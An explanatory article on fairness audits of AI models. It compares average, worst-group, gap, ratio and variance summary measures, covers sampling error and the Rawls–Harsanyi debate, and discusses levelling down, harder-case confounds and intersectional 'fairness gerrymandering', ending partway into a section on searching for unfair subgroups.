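# Worst-group and average fairness metrics in audits of AI models

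## What a fairness audit measures and how many group results become one number

A fairness audit is a systematic check of whether an AI model treats some groups of people worse than others. The auditor runs the model on many cases, sorts the results by group (such as sex, race, age or a combination of these) and compares the groups. The model may be a classifier, which assigns each case to a category, such as a hiring tool that recommends or rejects applicants or a program that decides whether two photographs show the same face. It may also be a generative model, which produces text or images. Two groups can be compared by subtracting one result from the other, but forty groups produce a long table, and anyone using it to choose between two models will want a single figure. The auditor can average the results over the groups or report the result for the group that fares worst, and these two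 figures sometimes rank the same models in opposite order.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, distinguishes internal auditors, who work for the organisation being audited, from external auditors it hires and third parties it does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. How much access third parties need is disputed. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, so they knew the true gap between two groups' average predictions for each classifier. They then tested how closely an auditor's neural network could estimate that gap using 4 to 100 queries. Extra queries and a larger network mattered more than access to the classifier's inner layers. An auditor who sees only outputs can therefore measure a lot with enough queries, although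 commercial hiring systems are very different from small classifiers trained on synthetic data.

### Results for one group

What an audit counts depends on the harm it is checking for. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, part of the guide to an open-source Python package, separates allocation harms, where a system unfairly withholds a job or a loan, from quality-of-service harms, where it works much better for one group than for another. For a tool that screens job applicants, the error rate is the share of all applicants it judges wrongly, and the selection rate is the share it recommends. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it recommends, and the false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants it screens out. These rates have different denominators, which matters a great deal in small groups. If a group of 500 applicants includes only 60 unqualified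 ones, its false positive rate is calculated from just those 60 people.

Several well-known fairness criteria require one of these rates to be equal in every group. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* defines demographic parity for a classifier as equal selection rates across groups, regardless of whether the decisions were correct. Equalised odds is stricter and requires both the false positive rate and the true positive rate (the share of qualified applicants whom the tool recommends) to match across groups.

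A generative model's output usually can't be checked against a correct answer, so the auditor has to define what counts as a bad output and count how often it occurs. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had a language model write 800 texts about each of four groups at work: Christian men, Christian women, Muslim men and Muslim women. They then scored the texts with fixed word lists. They flagged a text as stereotyped if it contained a word such as "submissive" or "fanatical", as demeaning if it contained one such as "lazy" or "untrustworthy", and as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". A group's rate for each flag is the share of its 800 texts that have it. Anyone can repeat this count, but it is crude, because the stereotype list also contains "traditional" and "quiet", which are often harmless, and no word list catches a stereotype conveyed through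 a story's plot.

Other auditors use a second language model as the judge. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took prompts from real conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT and generated replies to each prompt with the user's first name changed. A language model then judged whether the difference between two replies reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as suggesting a career in nursing to Mary and medicine to John. To account for random variation between replies, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the difference reversed the stereotype. For gender, the net rate was below 0.1 percent of pairs over random English prompts. This metric always compares two groups, unlike a word-list rate, which an auditor can compute for one group alone.

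Refusals can also differ by group. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three models about everyday situations, such as renting a room, that involved a person with a mental health condition. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans (72 percent) and 20 of 60 about Americans (33 percent). The other two models refused none.

### Subgroups

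*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) defines a subgroup as the part of a population that shares a fixed value of one or more protected attributes, such as age, gender or ethnicity. "Women" is a subgroup defined by one attribute, while "Black women" is intersectional because it combines two. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) calls fairness between groups defined by a single attribute "marginal".

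The number of subgroups grows quickly as an audit combines attributes. Two sexes and two racial categories make four subgroups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) combined five racial categories with eight age bands in a standard set of US census records, which made 40.

Splitting groups by a second attribute can also reverse a finding. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) examines a model that predicts whether law students pass the bar exam. Its false negative rate, the share of passing students whom the model predicted would fail, was 0.6 percent for women and 1.7 percent for men, so women seemed to fare better. When the students were also split by race, the rate was 3.9 percent for Black women and 1.5 percent for white men. Among the eight subgroups, the rate was lowest for Asian women, at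 0.2 percent, and highest for Black men, at 6.5 percent.

### The summary measures

A group result is the value of one metric within one subgroup. A summary measure is a number computed from all the group results. Lum and colleagues call the summary measure a meta-metric and the underlying metric the base metric.

An invented example shows how the main summary measures work. Two models classify the same 10,000 people, who fall into three subgroups.

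| Subgroup | People | Error rate, model 1 | Error rate, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 4% | 5% |
| B | 1,500 | 6% | 6% |
| C | 500 | 20% | 8% |

In the formulas below, K is the number of subgroups (here three), nₖ is the number of people in subgroup k, N is the total number of people, and Yₖ is the result for subgroup k, here an error rate. Ȳ is the unweighted mean of the subgroup results.

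| Summary measure | Formula | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted average | Σ nₖYₖ / N | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Unweighted group average (Ȳ) | Σ Yₖ / K | 10% | 6.3% |
| Worst-group value | max Yₖ | 20% | 8% |
| Max-min gap | max Yₖ − min Yₖ | 16 points | 3 points |
| Min-max ratio | min Yₖ / max Yₖ | 0.20 | 0.625 |
| Largest deviation from the average | max abs(Yₖ − Ȳ) | 10 points | 1.7 points |
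| Variance across groups | Σ (Yₖ − Ȳ)² / (K − 1) | 76 | 2.3 |

The population-weighted average is the ordinary error rate over everybody. Among 10,000 people, model 1 makes 510 errors (320 in subgroup A, 90 in B and 100 in C) and model 2 makes 530 (400, 90 and 40). Model 1 therefore makes 80 fewer errors than model 2 in A, the largest subgroup, and 60 more in C, the smallest, but the average reflects only the net difference of 20.

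The unweighted group average gives each of the three subgroups a weight of one third, whatever its size. One person in subgroup C therefore counts 16 times as much as one person in A, and the order of the models reverses, with 10 percent for model 1 and 6.3 percent for model 2.

The worst-group value uses only subgroup C and gives 20 against 8 percent. The auditor takes the minimum across groups for accuracy, where high is good, and the maximum for an error rate or any other measure of harm. *M²FGB* (2025), a paper on training models for their worst-off subgroup, gives both forms.

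The max-min gap subtracts the lowest group result from the highest, and the min-max ratio divides the lowest by the highest, so that 1 means equality. Some authors invert the ratio. Lum and colleagues list it as highest over lowest, which gives 5 for model 1 and 1.6 for model 2, so a reader has to check which version is in use. The impact ratio is a version for selection rates that is calculated for each subgroup by dividing its selection rate by that of the subgroup with the highest rate. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, treats an impact ratio under 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact.

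A ratio depends on whether the auditor counts failures or successes. Model 1's error rates run from 4 to 20 percent, a ratio of 0.20, but the same results expressed as accuracy run from 80 to 96 percent, a ratio of 0.83. The gap is 16 points either way. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for face verification, points out that ratios also become unstable when the lowest rate is close to zero. In the bar exam data, the ratio is about 0.04, largely because the model made almost no such errors for Asian women. The benchmark therefore also reports the worst result divided by the geometric mean of all K groups' results (the K-th root of their product), which is less affected by a single very low value. In the invented example, this measure is 2.6 for model 1 and 1.3 for model 2.

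The largest deviation depends on which average the auditor measures from. Lum and colleagues use the unweighted mean, which puts subgroup C 10 points away under model 1. Fairlearn has an option to measure from the overall value, which is the population-weighted average and puts the same subgroup 14.9 points away. In an unweighted mean of three groups, one group's bad result pulls the mean towards itself, which makes that group's deviation smaller.

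The variance uses every group result. Under model 1, the three deviations from the mean are −6, −4 and +10 points. Their squares sum to 152, and dividing by K − 1 = 2 gives a variance of 76. Because squared percentage points are hard to interpret, it helps to take the square root, which is 8.7 points for model 1 and 1.5 for model 2. A similar measure, the mean absolute deviation, averages the distances from the mean without squaring them (6.7 and 1.1 points). Some software instead uses inequality indices from economics, such as the generalised entropy index.

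Model 2 scores better on six of the seven measures in the table, but these results are not independent, because all six depend on the same 20 percent error rate in subgroup C. The two averages and the worst-group value measure the level of error. The gap, the ratio, the largest deviation and the variance measure only its spread, so a model that misjudged 20 percent of every subgroup would get a perfect score on all four. Whether 20 fewer errors overall can justify 60 more in the smallest subgroup is a moral question.

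### Sampling error

So far the error rates have stood as exact facts. In an audit they are estimates, because the people in the test are a sample of those the model will meet, and another sample would give somewhat different rates. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value. For a proportion p measured on n people it is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For subgroup C under model 1, p is 0.20 and n is 500, so the standard error is the square root of 0.16/500, or 1.8 percentage points. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it requires four times as many people.

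A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, here from 16.5 to 23.5 percent. The 95 percent means that if the auditor drew many samples and built an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate.

This simple interval is too narrow when samples are small. *Position* (2025), a paper on error bars in language model evaluations, found that nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 data points. With only a handful of people, the method fails. The worked example in Fairlearn's guide has 18 invented people in three groups, and the gap in false positive rates between the groups is 100 points. That gap compares a group with two people who could have been false positives to a group with one. For the group with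 two, the false positive rate is 100 percent and the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, an older alternative that still works for rates at or near 0 and 100 percent, gives 34 to 100 percent for the same two people.

With language models, the test questions can be a sample too. NIST, the US standards institute, compared models on a set of science questions and got wider intervals when it treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool instead of a fixed set. With the wider intervals, some pairs of models might no longer differ clearly.

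Noise in the group results carries over into summary measures. Some measures, such as the worst group's error rate, are also biased upward, because the highest of several noisy numbers is often one that chance has pushed up. In the example, model 1's lead on the population-weighted average is 0.2 points, no larger than the standard error of either average, so even 10,000 people are too few to be confident that it makes fewer errors overall. The noise matters less in subgroup C, where model 2's interval of 5.6 to 10.4 percent is far from model 1's.

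## Choosing between the average and the worst-off group

The population-weighted average measures total harm. An average error rate of 5 percent over 10,000 people means 500 errors, and a person picked at random has a 5 percent chance of an error. The gap, the ratio and the variance measure inequality between groups. The worst-group value measures how badly the model serves the worst-off group on the auditor's list. An auditor who reports only one of these measures is choosing which of these concerns matters. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, observe that researchers have often proposed fairness criteria with only a loose link to moral philosophy, which makes it hard to know when a criterion applies.

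### The argument for the worst-off group

A small group's result barely moves the population-weighted average. Suppose a group makes up 50 of 10,000 people, and a new version of a model raises its error rate from 20 to 60 percent. The 20 additional errors add only 0.2 percentage points to the average error rate. If the new version also lowers the error rate for the other 9,950 people by a quarter of a percentage point, the average error rate still falls.

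The arithmetic is correct, since every error counts once. The next step is a moral claim about complaints. Someone in the small group can object that the model is now wrong about people like her more often than it is right. Someone in the large group could object to keeping the old version, but only because his risk would stay a quarter of a point higher. If we compare these complaints one person at a time, hers is far stronger, so a rule that gives priority to the strongest complaint puts the worst-off group first. The whole argument depends on this person-by-person comparison, and a critic who thinks that many small complaints can together outweigh one large complaint will go back to the average.

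A limit on the worst-group value also protects larger groups that nobody checked separately. If no subgroup has an error rate above 8 percent, no group made by merging those subgroups can exceed 8 percent, because its rate is a weighted average of theirs. An auditor who caps the error rate for Black women, Black men, white women and white men has also capped it for women and for Black people. But a limit on the larger groups does not guarantee the same limit for their subgroups. Ghosh and colleagues describe a selection in which Black and white people pass in equal numbers, and so do men and women, although every Black man and white woman passes and every Black woman and white man fails. They also warn that practitioners tend to drop very small populations, such as Indigenous or transgender people, from their data, or to merge them into one general "protected" category. A worst-group limit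 does not protect a group that has disappeared from the data in this way, and the estimate for a small group that remains is noisy.

### Rawls and the min-max ratio

Papers on fairness metrics usually trace this reasoning to the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it, a situation he called the original position. One way to choose under such uncertainty is the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The difference principle, which Rawls defended for income and wealth, similarly requires inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

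Rawls denied that the difference principle is a simple consequence of the maximin rule for uncertain choices. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called the maximin criterion of equity and that rule "two very different things". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains why the rule is not enough to justify the principle. Maximin makes sense when every option but one carries a grave risk. But some rivals to the difference principle protect basic liberties, guarantee a decent minimum income, and maximise average welfare above that minimum. Under such a "restricted utility" principle, people could live with the worst position, so the extreme caution of maximin is no longer justified.

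Rawls's main argument against restricted utility was about reciprocity. Unlike the difference principle, restricted utility lets better-off people gain at the expense of those who are worse off, as long as the minimum holds. Rawls feared that this would produce a discouraged underclass whose members no longer felt part of society. He conceded that restricted utility was much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism. This matters for audits because an obvious rule for choosing a model, setting a floor and then minimising the average error, has the same structure as restricted utility.

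Rawls also had a narrower subject than most papers that cite him. His principle governs the basic economic institutions of a society, and it applies only after equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity are in place. The least advantaged are the lowest income class, for example unskilled workers. This suits a fairness audit in one respect, since Rawls compared the average prospects of social classes rather than the fortunes of individuals. But a hiring tool is not one of society's basic institutions, so an auditor who applies the principle to one still has to justify doing so.

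Ghosh and colleagues present their min-max ratio as being in the vein of Rawls. For selection rates, it equals the lowest impact ratio, which the auditor can check against the four-fifths rule. They extend the method well beyond yes-or-no decisions:

- If a classifier has several output categories, the auditor computes the ratio for each category and keeps the smallest.
- For a ranked list, the metric is a subgroup's share of the top k places divided by its share of the population, and the auditor takes the ratio of the lowest such value to the highest.
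- If the model outputs a continuous score, the auditor measures how far the distributions of scores differ for each pair of subgroups, using a statistic called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and reports the largest value.

All of these measure the worst case of inequality, which is different from the worst level of harm. In the bar exam data the ratio was about 0.04, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model fails. Yet the highest false negative rate was 6.5 percent, and a model that wrongly failed 30 percent of every subgroup would score a perfect 1, even though the least advantaged would be worse off under it. *M²FGB* (Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2025) cites the same book by Rawls but aims to make the highest group loss as low as possible, where loss is the measure of error that a model minimises in training. This aim is much closer to the difference principle. When an audit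 uses the word "Rawlsian", readers should check whether the auditor computed the inequality between groups or the loss of the worst-off group.

### Four patterns of justice

There are several alternatives to maximin. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) breaks a group fairness metric down into four choices: how to measure benefit or harm to the people affected, which groups to compare, who within each group has a claim to the benefit, and what counts as a just distribution. The paper calls the last choice the pattern of justice. Familiar criteria such as demographic parity and equalised odds differ in the earlier choices, but all require equality as the pattern.

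The patterns are easiest to compare on an example. Four invented models classify 9,000 people from a majority and 1,000 from a minority.

| Model | Error rate, majority | Error rate, minority | Total errors | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 15% | 15% | 1,500 | 15.0% |
| Q | 11% | 12% | 1,110 | 11.1% |
| R | 4% | 14% | 500 | 5.0% |
| S | 3% | 20% | 470 | 4.7% |

Baumann and colleagues state their rules in terms of expected benefit. The versions below use error rates instead, so lower values are better. Y₁ and Y₂ are the error rates of the two groups, w is a weight greater than 1, and t is a threshold.

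| Pattern | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Y₁ = Y₂ | P meets it |
| Maximin | lowest max(Y₁, Y₂) | Q, with 12% |
| Prioritarian, w = 2 | lowest w × max(Y₁, Y₂) + min(Y₁, Y₂) | R, with 32 |
| Sufficientarian, t = 15% | Y₁ ≤ t and Y₂ ≤ t | P, Q and R pass |

S, the model with the lowest average, wins under none of them.

The prioritarian rule is a compromise that counts everyone's errors but gives extra weight to those of the worse-off group. With w = 2, model R scores 2 × 14 + 4 = 32 and model Q scores 2 × 12 + 11 = 35. When w exceeds 3.5, Q has the lower, and therefore better, score. Maximin is the extreme case in which the weight is infinite. The rule as written ignores the sizes of the two groups, but an auditor could choose to account for them.

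Sufficientarianism holds that everyone should reach a set minimum and that inequality above it does not matter. Hertweck and colleagues illustrate its appeal with ten people who each need five units of a medicine or food to survive, when only forty units exist. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, but giving five units each to eight people saves those eight. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to justify the threshold. Among the example models, three meet a threshold of 15 percent, and none meets a threshold of 10 percent.

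Hertweck and colleagues also separate patterns that an auditor can check on one model from patterns that require comparing it with alternatives. Model P's error rates alone show that it meets the egalitarian rule, and an auditor can check a sufficientarian threshold in the same way. Maximin requires the best feasible result for the worst-off group, so an auditor who has tested only model R cannot tell whether 14 percent satisfies it without knowing whether a model like Q is feasible. Many audits examine a single product. When such an audit sets a limit on the worst-group value, it applies a sufficientarian rule, even if the auditor calls it maximin.

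Group metrics also differ from most theories of justice after Rawls in that they compare group averages, while the theories concern individuals. Hertweck and colleagues imagine six people who earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour, three from group A and three from group B. If the groups alternate, A averages 30 euros and B averages 40. If the three lowest earners all belong to B, B averages 20 and A averages 50. The worst-off individual earns 10 euros in both cases, so maximin over individuals ranks them equally, although the second looks much more like discrimination. The worst-group value distinguishes the two cases (30 against 20 euros), but it cannot reveal a badly treated person inside a group that does well on average. Hertweck and colleagues suggest looking at the worst-off 5 percent of people and asking whether members of each group are equally likely to be among them.

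### The objection from numbers

Maximin selects model Q over model R, which results in 20 fewer errors in the minority (120 instead of 140) and 630 more in the majority (990 instead of 360). It would still select Q if Q made only one fewer error in the minority than R.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) made this kind of objection to Rawls. He imagined a doctor with two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy. The other is dying of cancer, and the drug would give him a few more months. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug because he is worse off, but Harsanyi thought it was common sense to give it to the patient who would return to health. He objected most to the absolute priority the principle gives the worst-off person, whose trivial interests would override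 the most important interests of everybody else.

Harsanyi accepted the idea of choosing without knowing one's own place, and had used it before Rawls, but he disagreed about how a rational person would then choose. He argued that in a society of n members, the chooser should assume a 1/n chance of being each of them and maximise expected welfare, which amounts to maximising average welfare. A person who might be any of the 10,000 people in the example faces a 5 percent risk of an error under model R and an 11.1 percent risk under Q. She would prefer Q only if she put her chance of being in the minority above about 78 percent, but that chance is 10 percent. Harsanyi argued that following maximin means treating the worst position as certain or nearly certain, and he saw no rational ground for doing so. He also reversed the argument from complaints, writing that everyone except the worst-off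 person would have a legitimate complaint against an arrangement that gave that person's interests undue priority.

Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for institutions and not for doctors choosing between patients. Harsanyi answered in a postscript that his examples have nothing to do with scale. A national health service must also choose between favouring the patients who would benefit most and those who are most hopelessly ill, a decision that affects hundreds of thousands of people. Harsanyi seems right about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a better defence from Rawls's later work, where the difference principle covers people whose physical needs fall within the normal range, and other principles govern health care. This restriction excludes the antibiotic case, but it also excludes most AI models, so it doesn't help an auditor much.

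A more useful reply for audits is to give up absolute priority and keep some priority. That is what the prioritarian weight does. Pereira and colleagues do something similar in training. Their algorithm minimises

(1 − λ) × average loss + λ × worst-group loss,

where λ runs from 0 (only the average counts) to 1 (only the worst group counts). They prove that raising λ narrows the difference between the worst group's loss and the overall loss. Their reason for keeping the average is practical: once the worst group's loss is as low as the data allow, a pure worst-group objective gives the algorithm no reason to improve the result for anyone else. Applied to the error rates of the four invented models, the formula selects S when λ is below about 0.05, R from there to about 0.75, and Q above that. Here an auditor could be quite unsure about the right weight and still settle on R.

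Rawls's own refinement only addresses ties. When two options are equally good for the worst-off, his lexicographic version compares them for the second worst-off, then the third, and so on, which stops an auditor from ignoring gains to other groups. But Q and R don't tie, so Q still wins and the 630 extra errors remain.

Harsanyi allowed that maximin could serve as an approximation. He thought the two theories agreed in most practical situations, and that maximin had an advantage for problems such as setting income tax because it requires fewer detailed comparisons of different people's welfare. Maximin has a similar advantage in an audit. To use the worst-group value, an auditor has to know which group fares worst, but does not have to decide how many errors in one group outweigh one error in another.

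### Levelling down

Egalitarian measures face their own objection, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection. An organisation can make two groups equal by improving one group's results or by worsening the other's, and a gap measure improves either way. Model P is the extreme case, with no gap but worse results than Q and R for both the majority and the minority.

Pereira and colleagues show that the max-min gap can shrink when a model gets worse. Suppose a model for medical diagnosis has error rates e₁ < e₂ < e₃ < e₄ in four subgroups, so the gap is e₄ − e₁. If the lowest rate rises slightly, to e₁ + ε, the gap shrinks by ε, although the change has harmed one subgroup and helped none. The worst-group error rate is still e₄, so it shows no improvement.

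They also restate a theorem from earlier work, called "no unnecessary harm". Under this theorem, the model with the lowest possible worst-group loss does at least as well in every group as any model whose loss is the same in all groups. If the equal-loss model had a lower loss in even one group, it would have that lower loss in every group. Its worst-group loss would then be lower than the first model's, which is impossible because the first model's is the lowest possible.

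Levelling down can also result from counting the wrong thing. Baumann and colleagues describe a hospital with an expensive cancer drug that causes serious side effects in some patients. They measure outcomes in years of healthy life lost over the following year. A patient cured without side effects loses 0, an untreated patient loses 0.4, and a patient who has side effects loses 0.8. If p is the chance of avoiding side effects, a treated patient loses 0.8 × (1 − p) on average. This is less than 0.4 only for patients whose p is above one half, so the hospital treats exactly those patients. Minority patients have lower values of p, partly because clinical trials included too few of them, so the hospital treats a smaller share of them.

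Demographic parity would require equal treatment rates, so the hospital would have to treat minority patients for whom the drug does more harm than good on average. A patient with p = 0.4, for example, would lose an expected 0.48 years instead of 0.4. The hospital would probably also withdraw the drug from majority patients that it would have helped, leaving both groups worse off. This case is invented, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also reports cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness make certain subgroups significantly worse off.

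Egalitarians have two replies. The first is that an organisation should respond to a gap by collecting better data for the disadvantaged group instead of harming the better-off group. Baumann and colleagues accept this advice but point out that better data will still reflect inequalities in society, so equality may remain impossible without some loss. The second is that an auditor could demand equal results on condition that no group ends up worse off than it would be without any fairness requirement. This amended rule prevents levelling down while still treating inequality as a concern.

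Levelling down, or raising a better-off group's error rate to match the worst-off group's, does not change the worst-group value. If the majority's error rate under model R rose from 4 to 14 percent, 900 more people would suffer an error, but the worst-group value would stay at 14 percent. An auditor needs the average as well to detect this.

### Groups with harder cases

Another objection is that a high error rate may reflect the cases and not the model. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is as good as its inputs allow, giving the true probability of the outcome for every combination of inputs. They show that even this model will generally perform unequally across groups when the groups' data differ, and that more data cannot remove the difference.

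An invented example of a lender shows why. In both the majority and the minority group, the best possible prediction of repayment is wrong for 5 percent of applicants with long credit histories and 30 percent of those with short ones. In the majority, 90 percent of applicants have long histories, so the overall error rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 percent. In the minority, only 40 percent do, so the rate is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 30 = 20 percent.

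Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison to detect this. The auditor picks a control variable, such as credit history length, and reweights the whole test population so that the variable has the same distribution as in the group under study. The auditor then subtracts the reweighted population's error rate from the group's actual rate. For the lender's minority, the reweighted population has 40 percent long histories and a 20 percent error rate, so the difference is zero and the mix of credit histories explains the whole gap.

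Which variable to control for depends on how the groups differ. Controlling for the model's inputs works when they predict the outcome the same way in every group. If the groups differ only in how often the outcome occurs, and people with the same outcome have the same distribution of inputs in every group, the auditor should control for the outcome. This works only if the model does not use group membership. In the other situations studied, neither control is enough. Controlling for predicted risk still explains the differences between groups when the model is optimal for each group.

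A test of the method on US census data compared racial and ethnic groups on two prediction tasks. When the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, differences in the groups' inputs explained much of the difference in performance. When it predicted enrolment in public health insurance, these differences generally did not explain the gap, and adding race or ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group. The same inputs were related to enrolment differently in different groups, so harder cases in some groups were a poor explanation for the difference in performance.

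The controlled comparison can hide a badly fitted model, a serious limitation that Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the lender trained its model on very few people with short histories, and it now gets 45 percent of them wrong when 30 percent is achievable. The error rates for the minority and the reweighted population both rise to 29 percent, because the model makes the same mistakes about short histories in both groups. The difference between the two rates is still zero, even though better training would prevent nearly a third of the minority's errors. A controlled result therefore belongs beside the ordinary group results and cannot replace them.

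Even when a group's cases really are harder, the worst-group value correctly measures how badly the model serves that group. An applicant who would have repaid loses the loan whether the lender had too little data or a poor model. The lender may also be able to collect other information, such as records of rent payments, that makes the cases easier. The objection is strongest against a fixed pass mark. If no model can get a group's error rate below 20 percent, a 15 percent cap bans every model, and whatever replaces them may be better or worse for that group. The objection is much weaker when an auditor compares two models on the same people. In the earlier three-group example, model 1 misjudged 20 percent of subgroup C. Hard cases cannot explain that, because model 2 misjudged only 8 percent of the same 500 people.

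### Matching the summary to the decision

Hertweck and colleagues argue that different patterns of justice suit different contexts, and the objections above support this view. The average is the right figure when errors are minor, easy to correct and about equally harmful to everyone. For example, a company should use the average to estimate how many staff it needs to fix a document-sorting model's mistakes.

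Gaps and ratios between groups suit the allocation of a limited number of places. If an employer will interview exactly 50 people, a place that one group loses goes to someone else, so levelling down is less of a worry, and applicants are competing over each group's share. The four-fifths rule also compares groups this way.

The case for the worst-group value is strongest when a single error can do grave harm and the people affected have no good alternative. Baumann and colleagues consider maximin reasonable for the cancer drug because health decisions call for caution about risk. If a service becomes useless or dangerous below a certain level, a floor for every group fits better than maximin, and the average can then be used to choose among the models that meet it. With a 15 percent floor, this rule selects model R in the example.

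An auditor who is unsure could publish both the average and the worst-group value, which gives readers more information and rules out some options. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to weigh fairness against the decision maker's own goals. It discards every option that another option beats on both counts, and treats the choice among the rest as a question of values. Among the four models, P is ruled out because Q and R are lower on both the average and the worst-group value. Q, R and S remain because switching between any two of them improves one figure and worsens the other.

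A regulator cannot choose among those three by doing more calculation. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi started from different moral ideals, though readers often mistake their dispute for a technical one about decision theory. Rawls's model expresses autonomy and reciprocity between persons, and Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for everyone's combined welfare. A regulator takes a side in this dispute when it sets a pass mark. A limit of 6 percent on the average admits R and S, while a limit of 12 percent on every group admits only Q. If the regulator imposes both limits, all four models fail, and it has to decide which limit to relax. Raising the group limit to 14 percent admits R, and raising the limit on the average to 12 percent admits Q.

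## Deciding which groups can count as the worst

A worst-group value covers only the groups that the auditor examined. In the bar exam data, splitting the same students by race as well as sex raised the highest false negative rate from 1.7 to 6.5 percent. Whoever chooses the groups can easily overlook a badly served one, or leave it out deliberately to get a good score.

### Fairness gerrymandering

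Gerrymandering means drawing electoral districts so that one party wins a larger share of the seats than of the votes. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) borrowed the word for models that look fair on each attribute separately but not on combinations of attributes. Their example is the selection described earlier, which passes only Black men and white women. A less extreme example is the invented hiring tool below, which recommends 800 of 2,000 applicants.

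| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 150 of 300 (50%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| White | 370 of 1,000 (37%) | 270 of 600 (45%) | 640 of 1,600 (40%) |
| All | 520 of 1,300 (40%) | 280 of 700 (40%) | 800 of 2,000 (40%) |

Audits by sex and by race each find an impact ratio of 1, but the tool recommends only 10 percent of Black women, an impact ratio of 0.2 relative to Black men.

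The totals match because the differences cancel out. The tool recommends 10 Black women, 30 fewer than it would at the overall rate of 40 percent. To keep the rate at 40 percent for Black applicants and for women, it must recommend 30 extra Black men and 30 extra white women. It must then recommend 30 fewer white men. Thirty people are 30 percent of the Black women but only 3 percent of the white men, so the smallest combination has by far the largest gap.

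Courts have also had to decide which groups to recognize. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) cites *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over a seniority system that discriminated against Black women hired after 1970. The court would not let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, and the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate.

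Gerrymandering can also arise without anyone intending it. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) trained models on four real datasets to have equal false positive rates across groups defined by single attributes. When they searched the same data for unfairness to groups defined by combinations of attributes, they often found substantial unfairness.

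*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) found fewer combined effects in language models. The audit ran 13 open models on 10,000 Indian personas and compared the result for each of 738 subgroups with the sum of its attributes' separate effects. On average, only 3.0 percent of subgroups had scale scores that differed from this sum by more than chance would explain, though the pairing of gender identity with sexual orientation stood out in every model. But an auditor who skips combinations can still miss the worst-off subgroup, because separate effects add up. If a model marks people down 5 points for each of two attributes, people with both lose 10 points.

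### How combinations multiply

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), an interview study of people who work on fairness in companies, gives an example of five attributes with four options each. They make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Each combination specifies all five attributes, but an auditor may also want to check broader groups, such as Black women of any age. Adding "any" as a fifth option for each attribute gives 5⁵ − 1 = 3,124 subgroups, excluding the one that contains everybody.

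The number of groups grows faster with real categories. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) considers a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which together make 2,520 possible groups. The paper argues that it is unclear where an auditor should stop. Some practitioners in the interview study used written feedback from clients and users to find the groups their systems served badly. This is a sensible start, but it will miss people who don't complain or never became users.

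An auditor cannot demand fairness for every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues point out that the people a model misjudged are themselves a group, with an error rate of 100 percent, so any imperfect model would fail. They therefore consider only groups defined by a fairly simple rule based on protected attributes. The most readable rules are conjunctions, such as "female and Black and over 50". Kearns and colleagues also allow linear rules, which give each attribute a weight and include everyone whose total passes a cut-off.

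### Searching for the worst subgroup

A computer can check a few thousand subgroups one by one, but with a dozen attributes there may be millions. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always find an unfair subgroup in polynomial time, whether the groups are defined by conjunctions of attributes or by linear rules.

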